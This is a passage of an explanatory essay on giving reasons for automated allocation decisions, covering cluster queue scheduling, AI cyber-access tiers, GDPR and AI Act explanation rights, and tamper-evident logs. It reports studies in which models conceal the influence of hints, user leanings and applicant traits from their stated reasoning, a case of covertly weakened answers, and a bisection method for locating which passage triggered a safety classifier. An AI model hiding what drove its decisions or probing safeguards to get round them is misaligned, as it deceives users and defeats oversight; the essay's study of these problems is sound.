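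Hao and colleagues call the omissions concealment. Their evidence is that patterns of activity inside Qwen3-8B resembled ones linked to sycophancy, with a correlation of up to 0.56. That is the highest value across 50 requests on the smallest model, and it doesn't establish that the model intended to hide anything. Either way, a cluster helpdesk that asks the model at five o'clock why it delayed a job at noon gets a newly written reason, with the same weakness as the one Westminster council produced for Mr Ermakov.

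A reason written at the time of the decision is better, but the operator may find it only in the model's thinking and not in its answer. Young gave 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints pointing to a wrong option. In 10,276 of 41,832 runs, the model switched to that option. He then searched the model's thinking and the answer shown to the user separately for words that referred to the hint. For GPT-OSS-120B, he found them in 93.0% of the thinking sections and 0.0% of the answers. The averages for all 12 models were about 87.5% and 28.6%, although Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in 79.9% of its answers.

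Young thinks the models suppress the information. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, because the prompt asked only for a choice among four options, which left little room for reasons in the answer. Even so, a decision record that kept GPT-OSS-120B's answers and discarded its thinking would have lost every mention of the hint. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) also found that internal thinking tracked models' decisions more closely than the reasoning they showed to users, but only three of the eight models exposed their thinking.

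Young's two grading methods gave different rates for how often models' reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that it did in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases. The second method, which first searched for set phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6%. The gap was widest for hints that a Stanford professor favoured an option, where the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. The second method accepted any matching phrase about a professor's belief, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on that belief. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh under one method and first under the other, although Young writes that the ranking of the models stays stable across the two.

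How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its kind. By Claude's count, they acknowledged 79.4% of hints from an illicitly obtained answer key, but only 35.5% of hints that the model had chosen the same option before. Authority and consistency are the influences to worry about in a scheduler that sees its users' titles and its own past decisions.

Newer models show a related problem. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Each prompt asked for a view on a question, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and included a clue to the user's leaning. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. It either stated the leaning or left the model to infer it.

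When an answer matched the user's leaning, the researchers checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor it. For all 15 models, traces recorded this less often when the clue to the user's leaning came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. They also recorded it less often when the model had to infer the leaning. The gap between message and tool was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. An allocator would probably use a tool to fetch a requester's position and department from a database, and that is the case where traces recorded tailoring less often.

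Instructions helped only a little. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute information to its source, the gap narrowed for seven of the 15, though on Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because disclosure got worse for clues in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. A grader from a different model family reproduced the main pattern but often gave different rates. The measure can't show that the clue caused any particular answer, and the study didn't include any of the leading companies' closed models.

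### The question sets the standard

A model that states its standard of fairness may still use a different one when the question changes. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put models in the place of one of four people sharing ten items. In some prompts they asked whether the model found its share acceptable, and in others whether it wanted to swap with someone. Two formal standards of fairness are relevant. A share is *proportional* if its owner values it at a quarter or more of the total, and a division is *envy-free* if nobody would prefer another person's share.

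The researchers had a grader label the standard in the traces of three models. The results followed the question and the information in the prompt:

| Prompt | Most common standard in the traces |
| --- | --- |
| Is your share acceptable? (only own share visible) | Proportionality, 75–100% |
| Is your share acceptable? (all shares visible, others' valuations hidden) | Proportionality, 28–47% |
| Is your share acceptable? (others' valuations shown too) | Envy-freeness, 56–95% |
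| Do you want to swap? | The model's own gain, 65–97% |

When a division was in fact envy-free, however, the traces cited envy-freeness whatever the question. Changing the story from pirates to siblings or refugees had no consistent effect on how often the models judged a share fair. Han and colleagues conclude that accepting and swapping are different decisions, not just different wordings. The second grader, DeepSeek-R1, mostly agreed with the first, but its own traces were among those in the study.

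The judgments didn't always change with the question. People accepted 73% of shares under the first question and kept 31% under the second. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, the figures were 30% and 26%. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure rose from 25% to 46%.

These models judged their own shares, whereas an allocator divides resources among others. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, had older models divide goods among other people. In one of their examples, two people can receive goods they value at 45 and 40, with neither envying the other, or goods they each value at 35. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely chose equal satisfaction when they had to work out a division themselves, unless that division was also envy-free, but they consistently preferred equal satisfaction when they picked from a menu.

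A model may apply one standard when a site asks "Which job should start now?" and another when it asks "Which of these three schedules is fairest?" The wording of the prompt is part of the policy, so it needs a version number like any weight. Han and colleagues advise designers to have the model report which standard it used. A reader could then notice when the standard changes, but the model generates that report too, so someone still has to test it.

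### A test with one name changed

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for testing whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. The researchers gave seven models pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one respect. They flagged a factor if it shifted decisions and the models cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, over 2,500 applications, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. In one pair, it treated the same debt ratio as a decisive problem in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

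An operator could adapt this to a queue, using old prompts:

1. Choose 500 stored prompts in which two jobs compete for the same nodes, and confirm that the policy gives no weight to status.
2. Make two copies of each. In one, the owner of the first job is a doctoral student, and in the other a professor and institute director. Leave everything else alone, and put the title where the allocator normally receives it, because Gema and colleagues found that the location matters.
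3. Run both copies and count how often the order changes.
4. Make a third copy with a trivial change, such as a new job ID, to see how often the order changes anyway.
5. Read the reasons in every pair where the title changed the order, and count how many cite the title.

Suppose the 500 pairs come out like this:

| | Professor's job first | Professor's job second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student's job first | 180 | 20 |
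| Student's job second | 50 | 250 |

The job goes first 230 times (46%) with the professor's title and 200 times (40%) with the student's. Only the 70 pairs in which the order changed help show whether the title matters. In 50 of them the job goes first only with the professor's title, and in 20 only with the student's. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also use, squares the difference between these two counts and divides by their sum, giving (50 − 20)² / 70 = 12.9. If titles made no difference, a result at least that large would occur about three times in 10,000.

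Now suppose the reasons cite the title in six of the 70 pairs. The operator then has an influence of six percentage points that the reasons almost never mention. The four possible results call for different responses:

| Title changes the order? | Reasons cite the title? | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The reasons disclose the influence, and the allocator is breaking the policy |
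| Yes | No | The allocator is breaking the policy, and its reasons can't serve as rationales |
| No | Yes | The reasons name something that had no effect |
| No | No | No sign of a problem at this sample size |

Most of the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring were between three and five percentage points. A three-point effect in the same 500 prompts, with 70 changes in all, would give 15² / 70 = 3.2, which is below the usual threshold of 3.84, so the operator would need more prompts to detect it.

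The operator also learns little about any one job from the test. If 20 pairs changed against the professor by chance, about 20 of the 50 changes in the professor's favour were probably chance too. About 30 were due to the title, but nobody can tell which. To find out whether B lost its place at noon because of a professor's title, the operator would have to rerun that one prompt many times with each title. If A went first in 14 of 20 runs with the title and nine of 20 without, the difference could easily be luck. Counts of 70 and 45 out of 100 would be hard to explain by luck.

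Swapping titles finds influences that the stated reasons leave out, but the operator also needs to test whether the stated reasons affected the decision. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent, describes a measure that changes the factors a reasoning trace called decisive and checks whether the model then behaves as the trace implies. For example, if the allocator writes that B goes first because its owner has used less, the operator can swap the two owners' usage figures. If B still goes first almost every time, its owner's low usage wasn't the reason.

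Some traces pass both tests and still explain little. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports traces that give no false cause but leave out so much that a reader couldn't have predicted the decision from them. In a queue, an example would be "I considered fairness and efficiency and chose B."

### Letting the model read and a rule decide

Sharma and Kunkel suggest using language models as a front end and leaving the precise work to a solver or a rule-based checker. An operator could go further and use the model only to extract facts and a fixed formula to make the decision.

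Suppose A's owner writes, "I need 40 nodes for six hours for the last run of my thesis, which is due on Friday. The code saves its work every 30 minutes." The model fills in four fields: 40 nodes, six hours, a deadline on Friday, and safe to interrupt. The site's formula gives 900 points to any job with a documented deadline within a week, which is enough to put A ahead of B. The points come from a general rule, so they aren't an override.

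The reason for A's place is then faithful, because the formula used exactly the numbers given in the reason. Anyone can replay the decision from the stored fields, even after the provider has withdrawn the model. The fields may still not match the message, but A's owner can check that before submitting the job. The test with changed names also gets easier, because the same message from a student and a professor should produce identical fields, so a single difference that persists over repeated runs shows a fault.

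Extraction can still go wrong. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stick to a source when their task is to report it faithfully. On "opposing" sources, Claude Sonnet argued in 65.1% of its traces that the source was misinformation before departing from it, and GPT-4o most often departed from it without comment. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.3% of its traces classed as faithful. Errors of this kind should be much rarer in a queue, because a message asking for 40 nodes gives a model little to object to, but they might be more common when a request describes research on a dangerous virus.

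The choice of fields is a bigger risk. If one of them is "scientific importance, from 0 to 1", the decision again depends on the model's judgement. The formula would accurately show that A received 700 points for an importance of 0.7, but nobody would know why the model chose 0.7 or whether the owner's title had raised it. Each field therefore needs to be something a stranger could check against the message.

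Such a rule can't respond to a circumstance that has no field, such as another group needing A's results before its night at a telescope. It also fixes the balance between fairness and idle nodes in advance, whereas Jadhav and colleagues' scheduler could adjust it for each queue. It's unclear how much that flexibility helps, because they didn't compare the scheduler with a formula that uses backfill. Until someone does, the fixed rule is the better default for an operator that must give people reasons.

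A person can restore some of the lost judgement. The model could flag unusual messages for an administrator, who could override the decision and record the grounds for doing so. This takes staff time, and the operator would also have to test the flags with changed names, since a model that flags professors' messages more often than students' would reintroduce the same bias.

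## What the affected person may be told

An operator that knows exactly why B went ahead of A may still have good reasons not to tell A's owner everything. Part of the explanation concerns B's owner, whose working habits may be private. If an operator restricts a tool because it could help someone attack a power grid, fully explaining a refusal could show an attacker what to change in the next request.

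How much the operator should say depends on who is asking. A's owner needs enough information to accept the decision, correct a mistake or object. An auditor needs enough to check whether the stated reason is true. The public, including people considering applying for time on the cluster, needs to know the rules and whether the operator follows them.

### Job A's reason, written three times

The message to A's owner could read:

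> At noon your job was second in the queue, 800 points behind the first. The owner of the job ahead had used less of their promised share than you had, and this outweighed your job's longer wait and larger size. Your fair-share factor was 0.20, and a factor of 0.28 would have given the two jobs equal scores at that moment. Waiting won't put your job ahead of that one, but your factor should recover if you run less. Your account page lists the charges used to calculate it. If any of them aren't yours, you can reply to this message and a member of staff will check.

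The message leaves out the name of job B's owner and job B's exact factors, because job A's owner can check their own charges without them. It also leaves out the partition points and the tests for preemption, reservations and tiers, on which the two jobs were equal.

The auditor's version is shorter to read but has far more behind it:

> Job A had 3,900 points (age 500, fair-share 2,000, size 400, partition 1,000). Job B had 4,700 points (age 100, fair-share 3,500, size 100, partition 1,000). Settings version 12 was in use. Both jobs were in the same tier, and there were no preemptions, reservations or overrides. We have attached the noon snapshot of the queue, both owners' charges, and our message to A's owner.

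The operator may replace the names with codes but may not withhold anything else. The message belongs in the file because the auditor should also check that it matches what happened.

The public version doesn't mention job A at all:

> The cluster ranks jobs by past use, waiting time, size and partition. Past use can add up to 10,000 points and each other factor up to 1,000. Last month administrators changed the order by hand 12 times, nine of them because of a deadline. The table below gives the average wait for each department.

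Colleagues might recognise a research group from a 40-node job that had waited a week, even if the group was not named. The averages also show what A's owner could not learn from a single message, such as one department waiting twice as long as the rest.

### Who may use the most capable cyber tools

The same division is harder to make when an operator restricts access for safety. A model that finds software flaws can help both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them, and their requests may look alike.

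Early in 2026, OpenAI handled suspected cyber misuse mainly by redirecting requests. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers flagged suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity. Developers could see in their request logs which model had answered, but at first only a test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a notice. Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity.

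By the end of the year, both companies had programmes with separate tiers of access. A tier mostly reduces how often a model refuses security work, and some tiers also open up specialised models. The table summarises guidance from OpenAI in November and from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* in December:

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers | Blue (defence), Red (authorised attacks and vulnerability research) | Defense, Red Team, Specialized (tests of critical infrastructure) |
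| Open to individuals | Blue | Defense |
| Identity checks | Identity verification and a physical security key for individuals; organisations follow a separate process | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie; organisations also give their registration number |
| Criteria | Identity and trust, risk, intended use, contribution to cybersecurity | Lists of acceptable evidence for Red Team, and a description of the work for every tier |
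| Target for a decision | None given | Two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team, none for Specialized |
| After a refusal | Another attempt, if the system offers one | A new application after seven days |

Anthropic's lists of evidence are more useful to an applicant than OpenAI's four broad factors. A security testing firm can qualify for consideration with an official accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a software flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Such a firm with only one certified tester can see that it needs another. However, meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier together with the US government.

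Some of the less obvious criteria were public only for a time. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed five factors that could keep an organisation out, including the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over its access and whether it mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The list was gone by December. A firm that works mostly for police forces could have guessed in October why Anthropic had turned it down, but in December it might have had all the listed evidence and still not known the reason.

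OpenAI is more explicit about what it won't explain. According to its troubleshooting guide, if an account remains ineligible after verification, support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. In the same guide, OpenAI admits that a technical fault in verification led it to remove access from some individual Blue accounts. It apologised and invited these users to reapply under its current requirements, but didn't promise that they would get their access back.

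### What a blocked user sees

Classifiers still check individual requests after a user is approved for a tier. Anthropic runs them on every request to its Fable models and, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, to Opus 5 and 5.5. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable model may answer it instead. The user then sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. Some requests, such as attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning, aren't answered by another model.

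Developers who connect their own software to the models get slightly more detail. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a refusal response that includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a one-sentence explanation. When a refusal fits no named category, both fields are empty. Approved users of Daybreak may see a message that OpenAI has limited their access or switched models, or a `cyber_policy` error.

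A good notice also tells the user what to do next. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* reproduces one from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The notice named the cyber restrictions, linked to an application form for people with legitimate uses, and suggested an older model for anyone who kept getting refusals. Helton applied and was approved within a few days.

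None of these notices identifies the text that caused the refusal. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory from earlier conversations, so a user could rewrite a question several times when the cause was a paragraph in an attached document. The classifiers also flag harmless requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* calls the safeguards "intentionally broad" and warns people doing routine security work to expect frequent switches.

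Users can report a wrong block to Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies also accept appeals over accounts, as Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* and an OpenAI help page explain. But the guidance for someone who fails to get a cyber tier only offers the chance to try again, without a review of the first decision. This matters if that decision rested on a mistake that the applicant can't see and would therefore repeat.

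The programmes' guidance also omits the weight of each criterion and the number of applicants who fail. Anthropic says it considers "account trust signals" when it refines its safeguards, but doesn't list them. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the companies treat similar applicants alike.

### Published caps for subscribers

Providers now tell ordinary subscribers much more about how they ration use than they once did. An older Anthropic help article explained that limits let many people try Claude for free. That gave a reason for having limits, but didn't explain why a particular person had reached theirs when they did. In March 2026, PYMNTS reported that Google and Anthropic were publishing hard limits instead of describing access vaguely.

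A published usage cap can explain most of an allocation decision. On Anthropic's Max and Ultra plans, for instance, the Mythos and Fable models together can account for up to half of the weekly limit. A subscriber who reaches that cap knows which rule applied and that they can continue by paying for extra use or choosing another model. But they will find it hard to verify that the cap was applied correctly unless they also know the size of the weekly limit and how much each request counts towards it.

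The providers can safely tell subscribers what the cap is, because knowing it helps them plan their use but doesn't let them exceed it. Disclosing exactly what a classifier looks for is riskier, since a subscriber may use those details to get past it.

Providers sometimes change their published caps, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did over the summer, so a subscriber who asks about an earlier refusal needs to know the cap that applied at the time. A dated history of limits would take little work to publish and would reveal nothing that subscribers hadn't already seen.

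### Four grounds for saying less

Operators that withhold reasons usually cite the risk of people gaming the system, security, other people's privacy or trade secrets. The strength of each justification depends on what the operator wants to withhold.

*Gaming* means getting a better place in the queue without having a better claim to it. If A's owner learns that a fair-share factor of 0.20 was too low, they might submit the job through a colleague's account that has a factor of 0.35. A would then have 5,400 points and rank ahead of B, although the same person would be using the machine.

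But a lot of what operators might call gaming is harmless or even useful. If users learn that job C started early because of its one-hour limit, some will declare more accurate limits, and the scheduler's forecasts will improve. Other tricks don't work. If A's owner asked for all 100 nodes to gain size points, the job would have 4,500 points, still 200 short of B, and it couldn't start until the whole cluster was free. The operator can therefore publish the formula and keep secret only its methods for detecting borrowed accounts. An auditor should see those methods, since they might wrongly flag people who just share a project.

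*Security* is a stronger reason to withhold an explanation, because the explanation could help somebody do harm. Suppose a classifier blocks a request made up of 20 passages because of one of them. If the notice identifies that passage, an attacker can rewrite it at once. Even if the notice gives no reason, the attacker can find the passage in at most five tries by testing half of the remaining passages each time.

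Anthropic briefly hid a restriction from the users it affected. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model would give weaker answers, without telling the user, when it detected certain requests about developing advanced AI models. A paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, its published safety documentation, revealed the policy. Anthropic expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company reversed it the day after releasing the model.

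*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement from Anthropic that makes the best case for secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to build. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and so catch fewer harmless requests. The company also told Goldman that users might see more false alarms as it refined the classifiers.

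A person who isn't told that an answer was deliberately weakened may rely on it, and has no reason to look elsewhere or report a mistake. Users therefore couldn't have tested the claim that the hidden safeguard made few errors. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a safety measure from a commercial one. The policy researcher Dean Ball told his followers that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic's current documentation describes this category as help with developing competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict, so a user told only that the refusal was for safety would not know the whole reason.

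The episode shows what users lose when a safeguard is hidden, but it doesn't prove that hiding one is always wrong, because it involved AI development and not, say, instructions for making a pathogen. A better default is to tell users about every refusal or switch and its category, and to give the triggering passage, the classifier's score and its threshold only to an auditor. The operator can also make probing expensive. Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has produced no output, including those for biology and AI development, where it measures few false alarms. It doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity. Honest users who are wrongly blocked in the charged categories also pay, which gives them a further claim to a working complaints process.

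*Privacy* unavoidably conflicts with explanation in a queue, because any reason why B went before A reveals something about B. The message to A's owner includes B's lead of 800 points but not B's fair-share factor. If it also included B's 1,500-point lead on fair-share, A's owner could divide that by the weight of 10,000 and add their own factor of 0.20 to get B's exact factor, 0.35.

Even from the message as written, a reader can narrow down B's fair-share factor. B must have 4,700 points, of which 1,000 are for the partition. B has fewer age and size points than A, so together these come to less than 900. B's fair-share factor is therefore between 0.28 and 0.37. This range may not matter on a cluster with 2,000 users, but in a group of four it could reveal who had been working less. A small site could leave out the 800 points and the figure of 0.28, and have an auditor confirm the comparison.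 However, withholding B's factor from the message has no privacy benefit if users can already run `sprio` on the whole queue.

*Trade secrets* matter most with learned models. A company that has spent years training a scheduler could lose its advantage if a customer passed the parameters to a competitor. But a customer who wants to know why a job waited has little use for the parameters. They need their own inputs, the main influences on the result and some idea of what would have changed it. The operator can usually provide these without revealing how to build the model. A site running Slurm has an even weaker case for secrecy, since SchedMD publishes the priority formula.

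An auditor's access helps the person in the queue only if the auditor is independent and can tell that person that something was wrong. A case from Austria shows why someone has to compare the summary with the decision.

### A ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and supplied a score that suggested her credit was very good. Either this was not the score used in the refusal, or the agency had explained it incorrectly. The agency also claimed that trade secrets entitled it to say no more.

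An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had disclosed enough. Another court then appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her personal data, the formula, the value the agency had given her on each factor and the ranges that produced each value. To let her check these, he also wanted the agency to list scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

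The Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required. Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions only in certain cases, such as when a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 lets people obtain their own data and, for decisions of this kind, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

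The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that this is a genuine right to an explanation. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so a plausible account of some other procedure is not enough. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is also insufficient, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it may be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. The message about a factor of 0.28 does this for job A.

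Under the ruling, an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket exclusion of the person's right to an explanation in cases involving trade secrets.

### When a queue or a refusal falls under the law

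Slurm ranks A and B without human involvement, and a person's past usage is personal data. But a two-hour delay has no legal effect and is hardly as significant as losing access to credit, so A's owner almost certainly has no right to an explanation under these provisions. They can still ask for their own data under Article 15, including the charges behind the 0.20. They could also have wrong entries corrected, which may be more useful than an explanation.

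A doctoral student would have a better case if a year of delays had kept them from finishing a thesis. If the case succeeded, the university would have to explain how past usage had affected the student's place in the queue, and a link to Slurm's manual wouldn't be enough. If the university wanted to withhold B's usage, it would have to give that information to the authority or court. A company waiting for GPUs would have no right to this explanation, since the GDPR protects only human beings.

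Whether Article 22 applies to a decision about tool access depends on who made it and what the person lost. Getting one answer from a weaker model probably isn't a significant loss. A freelance security researcher who loses most of their work because an automated check rejected them might have a claim, though the availability of other models would weaken it. If Article 22 applied, a person would have to be able to intervene. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a result, but other staff might be able to. Article 22 wouldn't cover a tier that people grant after a careful review, because that decision isn't solely automated.

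Using an outside firm doesn't necessarily avoid the duty to explain. Dun & Bradstreet owed CK an explanation although the phone company had refused the contract. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* describes a similar arrangement in Germany, where a credit agency calculated scores and its clients made the final decisions. A supplier could also owe an explanation if a university automatically follows its priority scores.

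Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people the right to ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply when a human made the final decision with the system's help. It does not apply where other EU law already provides this right.

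The right also covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. People waiting in a scheduler's queue therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86 if the scheduler is high-risk because it is a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. An employer's system is more likely to be covered, because the list includes AI that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits. That might include a model that gives engineers computing time or tools based on an estimate of their productivity. Since the high-risk rules for these uses don't apply until December 2027, it is doubtful whether anyone could rely on the right before then.

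| Situation | Explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under Article 86 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job A starts two hours late | No, but its owner can get their own data | No |
| A student's jobs wait for most of a year | Arguable | Probably not |
| A company's job waits | No | No |
| A weaker model answers one request | Probably not | No |
| An automated check shuts a freelance researcher out of a cyber tier | Arguable | Probably not |
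| An employer's AI rations tools by workers' behaviour | Arguable, if no person decides | Possibly, once the rules apply |

Where neither law applies, users have to rely on what the operator has promised them or, if it is a public body in England, on the common-law duty to give reasons.

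## Whether the record itself can be trusted

An auditor who checks the message to A's owner works from a snapshot of the queue that the operator supplied. Somebody might have edited the snapshot after A's owner complained, or the scheduler might never have recorded one of the waiting jobs. Either way, the auditor could confirm a reason that isn't true. A record has *integrity* if nobody has changed its entries since the system wrote them, and *completeness* if it contains every event it should. Cryptography protects integrity well, but it can't detect an event that nobody recorded, so completeness needs a different remedy.

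### A queue log with three entries

A hash, or short fingerprint, changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the text behind it. In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a service that decides which tools an AI agent may use, computes each hash from the previous hash, the entry's number and its contents. For the cluster's afternoon, with invented hashes cut to four characters, the chain might look like this:

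| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12:00, B ranked above A, 4,700 points to 3,900 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 12:00, C started on five nodes | 7c1e | b402 |
| 3 | 14:00, B started on ten nodes | b402 | 19da |

Suppose an administrator later changes A's score in entry 1 to 3,400, so that A seems to have lost by more. The altered entry no longer hashes to 7c1e, and anyone who recomputes the chain will see the break. But the administrator can recompute all three hashes in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will be consistent.

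The scheduler signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who gets into the database without the secret key can't forge an entry. But the operator usually holds the secret key, so signatures give A's owner little protection against the operator.

To detect a rewrite of the whole record, somebody else has to keep a *checkpoint*, a copy of the latest hash. For example, another department might receive "three entries, ending in 19da" just after 2 p.m. If an administrator rewrites entry 1 that evening, the final hash will no longer match the department's copy, which the administrator can't change. The design in *aiAuthZ* also needs an outside copy to detect a rewrite of the whole table.

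*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports that, in a short test, a signed chain exposed edited entries and forged signatures but not the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. If someone deletes the last of three entries, the first two still form a valid chain. The department's 2 p.m. checkpoint would expose the deletion of anything the scheduler had written by then, but the operator can still rewrite newer entries until the next checkpoint.

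A chain doesn't have to keep personal data forever. In *aiAuthZ*, the hashes cover a digest of each request, not the encrypted request itself, so the operator can erase old requests, log the erasure as a new entry, and still verify the chain.

### The job that isn't in the log

Suppose there is also a job E, which its owner submitted two days before noon. It needs ten nodes and has a fair-share factor of 0.50, so it should have had about 6,240 points and ranked above B. Because of a fault, the scheduler dropped it without logging anything. The log has the same three entries. The hashes match, the signatures are valid, and the checkpoint is still 19da, because nobody has changed the log.

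*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal because the recorder protects the events that reach it but can't guarantee that every event does. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) grade integrity at four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The log without E could reach the highest level. They separately measure how many relevant actions appear in the record, and a missing field can also prevent them from determining whether an action complied with the policy.

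Records can go missing by accident. In December 2024 an administrator at Sandia National Laboratories reported that two of its six Slurm clusters had randomly stopped writing jobs to their shared accounting database. SchedMD's support ticket *Jobs not writing to the database* (2024) describes schedulers that kept running and logging normally. Slurm's check for runaway jobs, which can reveal such mismatches, found nothing until somebody restarted the scheduler. The laboratory lost three days of job data in one weekend failure. The administrator noticed only because the live queue and the database disagreed. Recomputing users' past usage from that database would have given figures that were too low.

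Slurm can also discard records by design. If the database falls behind and the queue of messages waiting for it fills up, the scheduler by default discards some of them, starting with the least important types. The Sandia administrator found no sign that this had happened. In 2019 SchedMD added a setting that stops the scheduler instead, according to its *Tunable to set behavior when dbd.msgs is at capacity*. The operator has to choose between risking a gap in the accounts and risking a halt in scheduling.

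People have left requests out of a queue on a much larger scale. *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), examined how the VA's Phoenix hospital system scheduled appointments. About 1,400 veterans were on the official electronic waiting list, but the review found over 3,500 more who were waiting and not on it. Of 79 employees interviewed, 28 had printed out patients' details for scheduling or received such printouts. Staff said they had kept the papers in their desks for days or weeks before booking an appointment or adding the patient to the list.

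Thirty of the 79 said they had used the wrong desired date for an appointment, which made the wait look like zero days. Some employees described more than one of these practices. Time reported that in a sample of 226 veterans, the official average wait was 24 days and the real average was 115. A hash chain over the official list would have verified even though 3,500 people were missing from the list, and it would have preserved the false dates. Many of the missing people were on unofficial waiting lists, which no check of the official list could have revealed.

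### Turning a promise into a claim that somebody can check

An auditor needs to know which events should be in the record before looking for gaps. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts a rule from professional auditing, where auditors check that the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before they accept a job. A claim is auditable if it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so it can't be audited, whatever the logs contain.

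Many sites make a promise like "our queue is first come, first served within each class". It sounds precise, but "come" could mean the time of submission or the time the job became eligible, and "served" could mean that the scheduler considered the job or that it started. The promise also leaves out backfill and overrides. A site could rewrite it like this:

| Element | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Policy and version | Queue policy, version 4. Jobs in a class start in the order in which they reached the submission gateway. A later job may start first only if its time limit ends before the forecast start of every earlier job, or if a recorded override names it. |
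| Actions and period | All jobs in the "standard" class that were waiting or started between 1 and 31 March |
| Records and writers | Arrivals, time limits and cancellations: the gateway, run by central IT. Classes and administrators' permissions: the authorization server, run by the identity team. Starts and ends: meters on the nodes, run by the facilities team. Forecasts and overrides: the allocator, run by the cluster team. |
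| Decision rule | One of the three verdicts below |

The rewritten claim is narrower than the slogan, since it covers one class for one month and allows two exceptions. The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish at least one start that broke the policy.
- *Supported*: the records show that nothing in scope is missing, and every start followed the policy.
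- *Undecidable*: neither of these holds. The auditor then names the record that would have settled the question.

Suppose jobs A, B and C are all in the standard class. C may start early, at noon, because its hour ends before the scheduler expects to start A or B. If B starts at 2 p.m. with a time limit that runs past A's forecast start, it has overtaken A, which arrived more than five days earlier. Without an override, that one start contradicts the claim for the whole of March, even if 10,000 other jobs started in order.

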